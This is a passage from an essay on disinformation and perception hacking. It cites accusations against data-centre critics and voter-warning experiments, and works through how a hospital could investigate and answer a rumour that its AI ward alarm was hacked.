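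Some public figures have dismissed critics this way. Richards reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of protests against his planned data centre in Utah were proxies for the Chinese government. O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?* reports that in September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed concerns about data centres' water use as "propaganda by our adversaries".

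O'Leary made his accusation before either OpenAI or Alethea had published a report, so people who want to discredit critics don't need one. Roth also offers no evidence that anyone has stopped speaking out. His worry is still reasonable, because a report by a well-known company makes the accusation sound more credible.

The usual reply is that foreign actors exploit real debates rather than create them. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, said this to the New York Times, and Alethea itself calls the opposition to data centres real. Roth cites a March 2026 Gallup survey that supports them, in which 71% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, opposed a data centre in their area. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, notes that opposition grew so quickly that people suspected outside help, but finds the evidence for significant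 Chinese influence weak. A couple of hundred accounts with hardly any audience could not plausibly have caused a change of that size.

Brandt's reply doesn't fully answer Roth, since officials can accept that a debate is real and still use foreign involvement as an excuse to ignore it. A better safeguard is to judge the claim separately from the person making it. A data centre that raises electricity bills does so whether a local resident or a paid operator points it out. The same applies to a complaint that the ward alarm misses patients.

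### How an operation can gain from seeming larger than it is

Perception hacking is an attempt to make people believe that an operation is more powerful than it is. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, describes two examples in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*. Before the 2018 American midterms, Russian actors falsely claimed to have a large presence on social media and to control the result. In 2020, Iranian operators emailed people unsubstantiated claims that they had hacked voting systems.

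An operation like this can succeed without changing how anyone votes, because people who believe the claim may distrust a sound result or decide not to vote. The operators also don't need many followers if journalists and officials repeat the claim. Gleicher therefore warned that the people behind these campaigns want them to be overstated.

Even an exposed operation can do harm. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that people who learn of fake accounts, especially large numbers of them, may become suspicious of genuine sources too. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) contends that some adversaries consider it a success if audiences stop believing any source. A loud warning that foreign agents are attacking trust in medical AI could therefore help those agents weaken it. Patients might remember the claim that something was wrong with the hospital's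 computers but forget that it was false.

Specific warnings can help, however. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment that warned some American voters about election rumours in advance, including a rumour about hacking. The table shows how belief in the hacking rumour changed from its starting level, in percentage points:

| Voters | Right after, warned | Right after, not warned | At a later survey, warned | At a later survey, not warned |
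|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −2.6 | +3.7 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Independents | −6.5 | +3.9 | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| Republicans | −7.6 | +10.3 | −2.6 | +3.1 |

The warning reduced belief in all three groups, but most of the effect had faded by the later survey. Among Republicans, for example, the gap between warned and unwarned voters shrank from 17.9 points to 5.7. Elections are much more partisan than hospital alarms, so the size of the effect may differ in hospitals. The results still suggest that a hospital should explain how it protects and checks its alarm before any rumour starts, and repeat the explanation from time to time.

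### Answering a rumour about the ward alarm

Suppose an anonymous account posts that hackers have broken into the hypothetical ward alarm and are hiding the fact that some patients are getting worse. The procedure below follows from the cases above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

**1. Establish whether the claim is true.** The hospital shouldn't deny the hack before it has looked. It can say straight away that it is investigating, that nurses are measuring patients by hand, and when it will next report. "Hacked" could mean several things, each of which needs its own check:

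| What the rumour might mean | How to check | What the hospital could say if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entered the network | An outside investigator examines the access logs | "The investigator found no sign of a break-in during this period" |
| Someone altered readings | Compare them with nurses' measurements | "They matched about as often as usual" |
| Someone altered scores or blocked warnings | Run stored readings through a clean copy of the software | "The clean copy gave the same scores and warnings" |
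| Someone copied patients' data | Examine records of data leaving the network | "We found no unexplained transfers" |

The hypothetical ward compares sensor readings with nurses' measurements 180 times a day, and about 5% don't match even when everything works. Over ten days, the hospital should expect about 90 mismatches in 1,800 comparisons. If an attacker had noticeably altered another 5% of readings, the number of mismatches would nearly double. But altering one patient's readings for an hour might not show up, so the hospital can't honestly say that tampering was impossible.

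The hospital should publish evidence that outsiders can check, because believing a statement that the rumour is "entirely false" requires trusting the institution whose honesty is in question. This should include the investigator's methods and the number of mismatches, along with the number it would normally expect. The hospital can't post patients' records online, but it can let a regulator or an independent security team examine them. DiResta describes a similar arrangement at the old Twitter, which removed fake accounts and then gave researchers the data so they could reach their own conclusions.

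**3. Admit real faults.** The rumour may have started with a real fault, such as a sensor that came loose last month and left its last reading on the screen. If so, the hospital should admit the fault, explain how it differs from a hack, and report what it has fixed. It should also publish the alarm's ordinary limits, including that it misses 4 of every 20 deteriorations. If a reporter discovers this after the hospital has called the alarm safe, people will have good reason to doubt its denial of the hack too.

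**4. The hospital shouldn't name culprits without proof.** It may be able to show that an account is fake but not which country it belongs to, and even knowing the country wouldn't identify who gave the orders. The person behind the post might be a foreign operator, a former employee or a frightened relative. The hospital can send what it knows to the police and the platform without speculating in public. Patients mainly need to know whether the alarm works, which doesn't depend on who raised the question.

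**5. The hospital should measure whether trust changed.** It needs a survey from before the rumour to compare with one afterwards, and both should ask about the alarm itself instead of "AI". Counting angry comments is a poor substitute because most people never comment. If the hospital surveys a different 400 people each time and about 70% trust the alarm, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six points. Surveying patients at a similar hospital that the rumour never reached would help separate the rumour's effect from that of other news. The hospital should also record how many patients refuse to wear sensors, since people may express distrust and accept the system anyway.

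The hospital must also decide how widely to respond. Suppose that half of the people who see the rumour believe it, that a denial would halve that share, and that 2% of people who first hear of the rumour through the denial become suspicious. A press release would reach 20,000 people, including everyone who had seen the rumour. If 300 people had seen it, the release would reassure 75 of them and make 394 others suspicious. If 10,000 had seen it, the release would reassure 2,500 and make 200 others suspicious. With these invented figures, a press release does more good than harm only if more than about 1,500 people have seen the rumour.

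Below that number, the hospital should reply where the rumour is circulating and speak directly to patients, families and staff on the ward. This calculation applies only to a false rumour. If the investigation finds a break-in, the hospital has to tell everyone it may have affected, however few people saw the post. Trust in the alarm should then fall until engineers have fixed it and the hospital has retested it, so a follow-up survey that showed no change in trust would be a bad sign.
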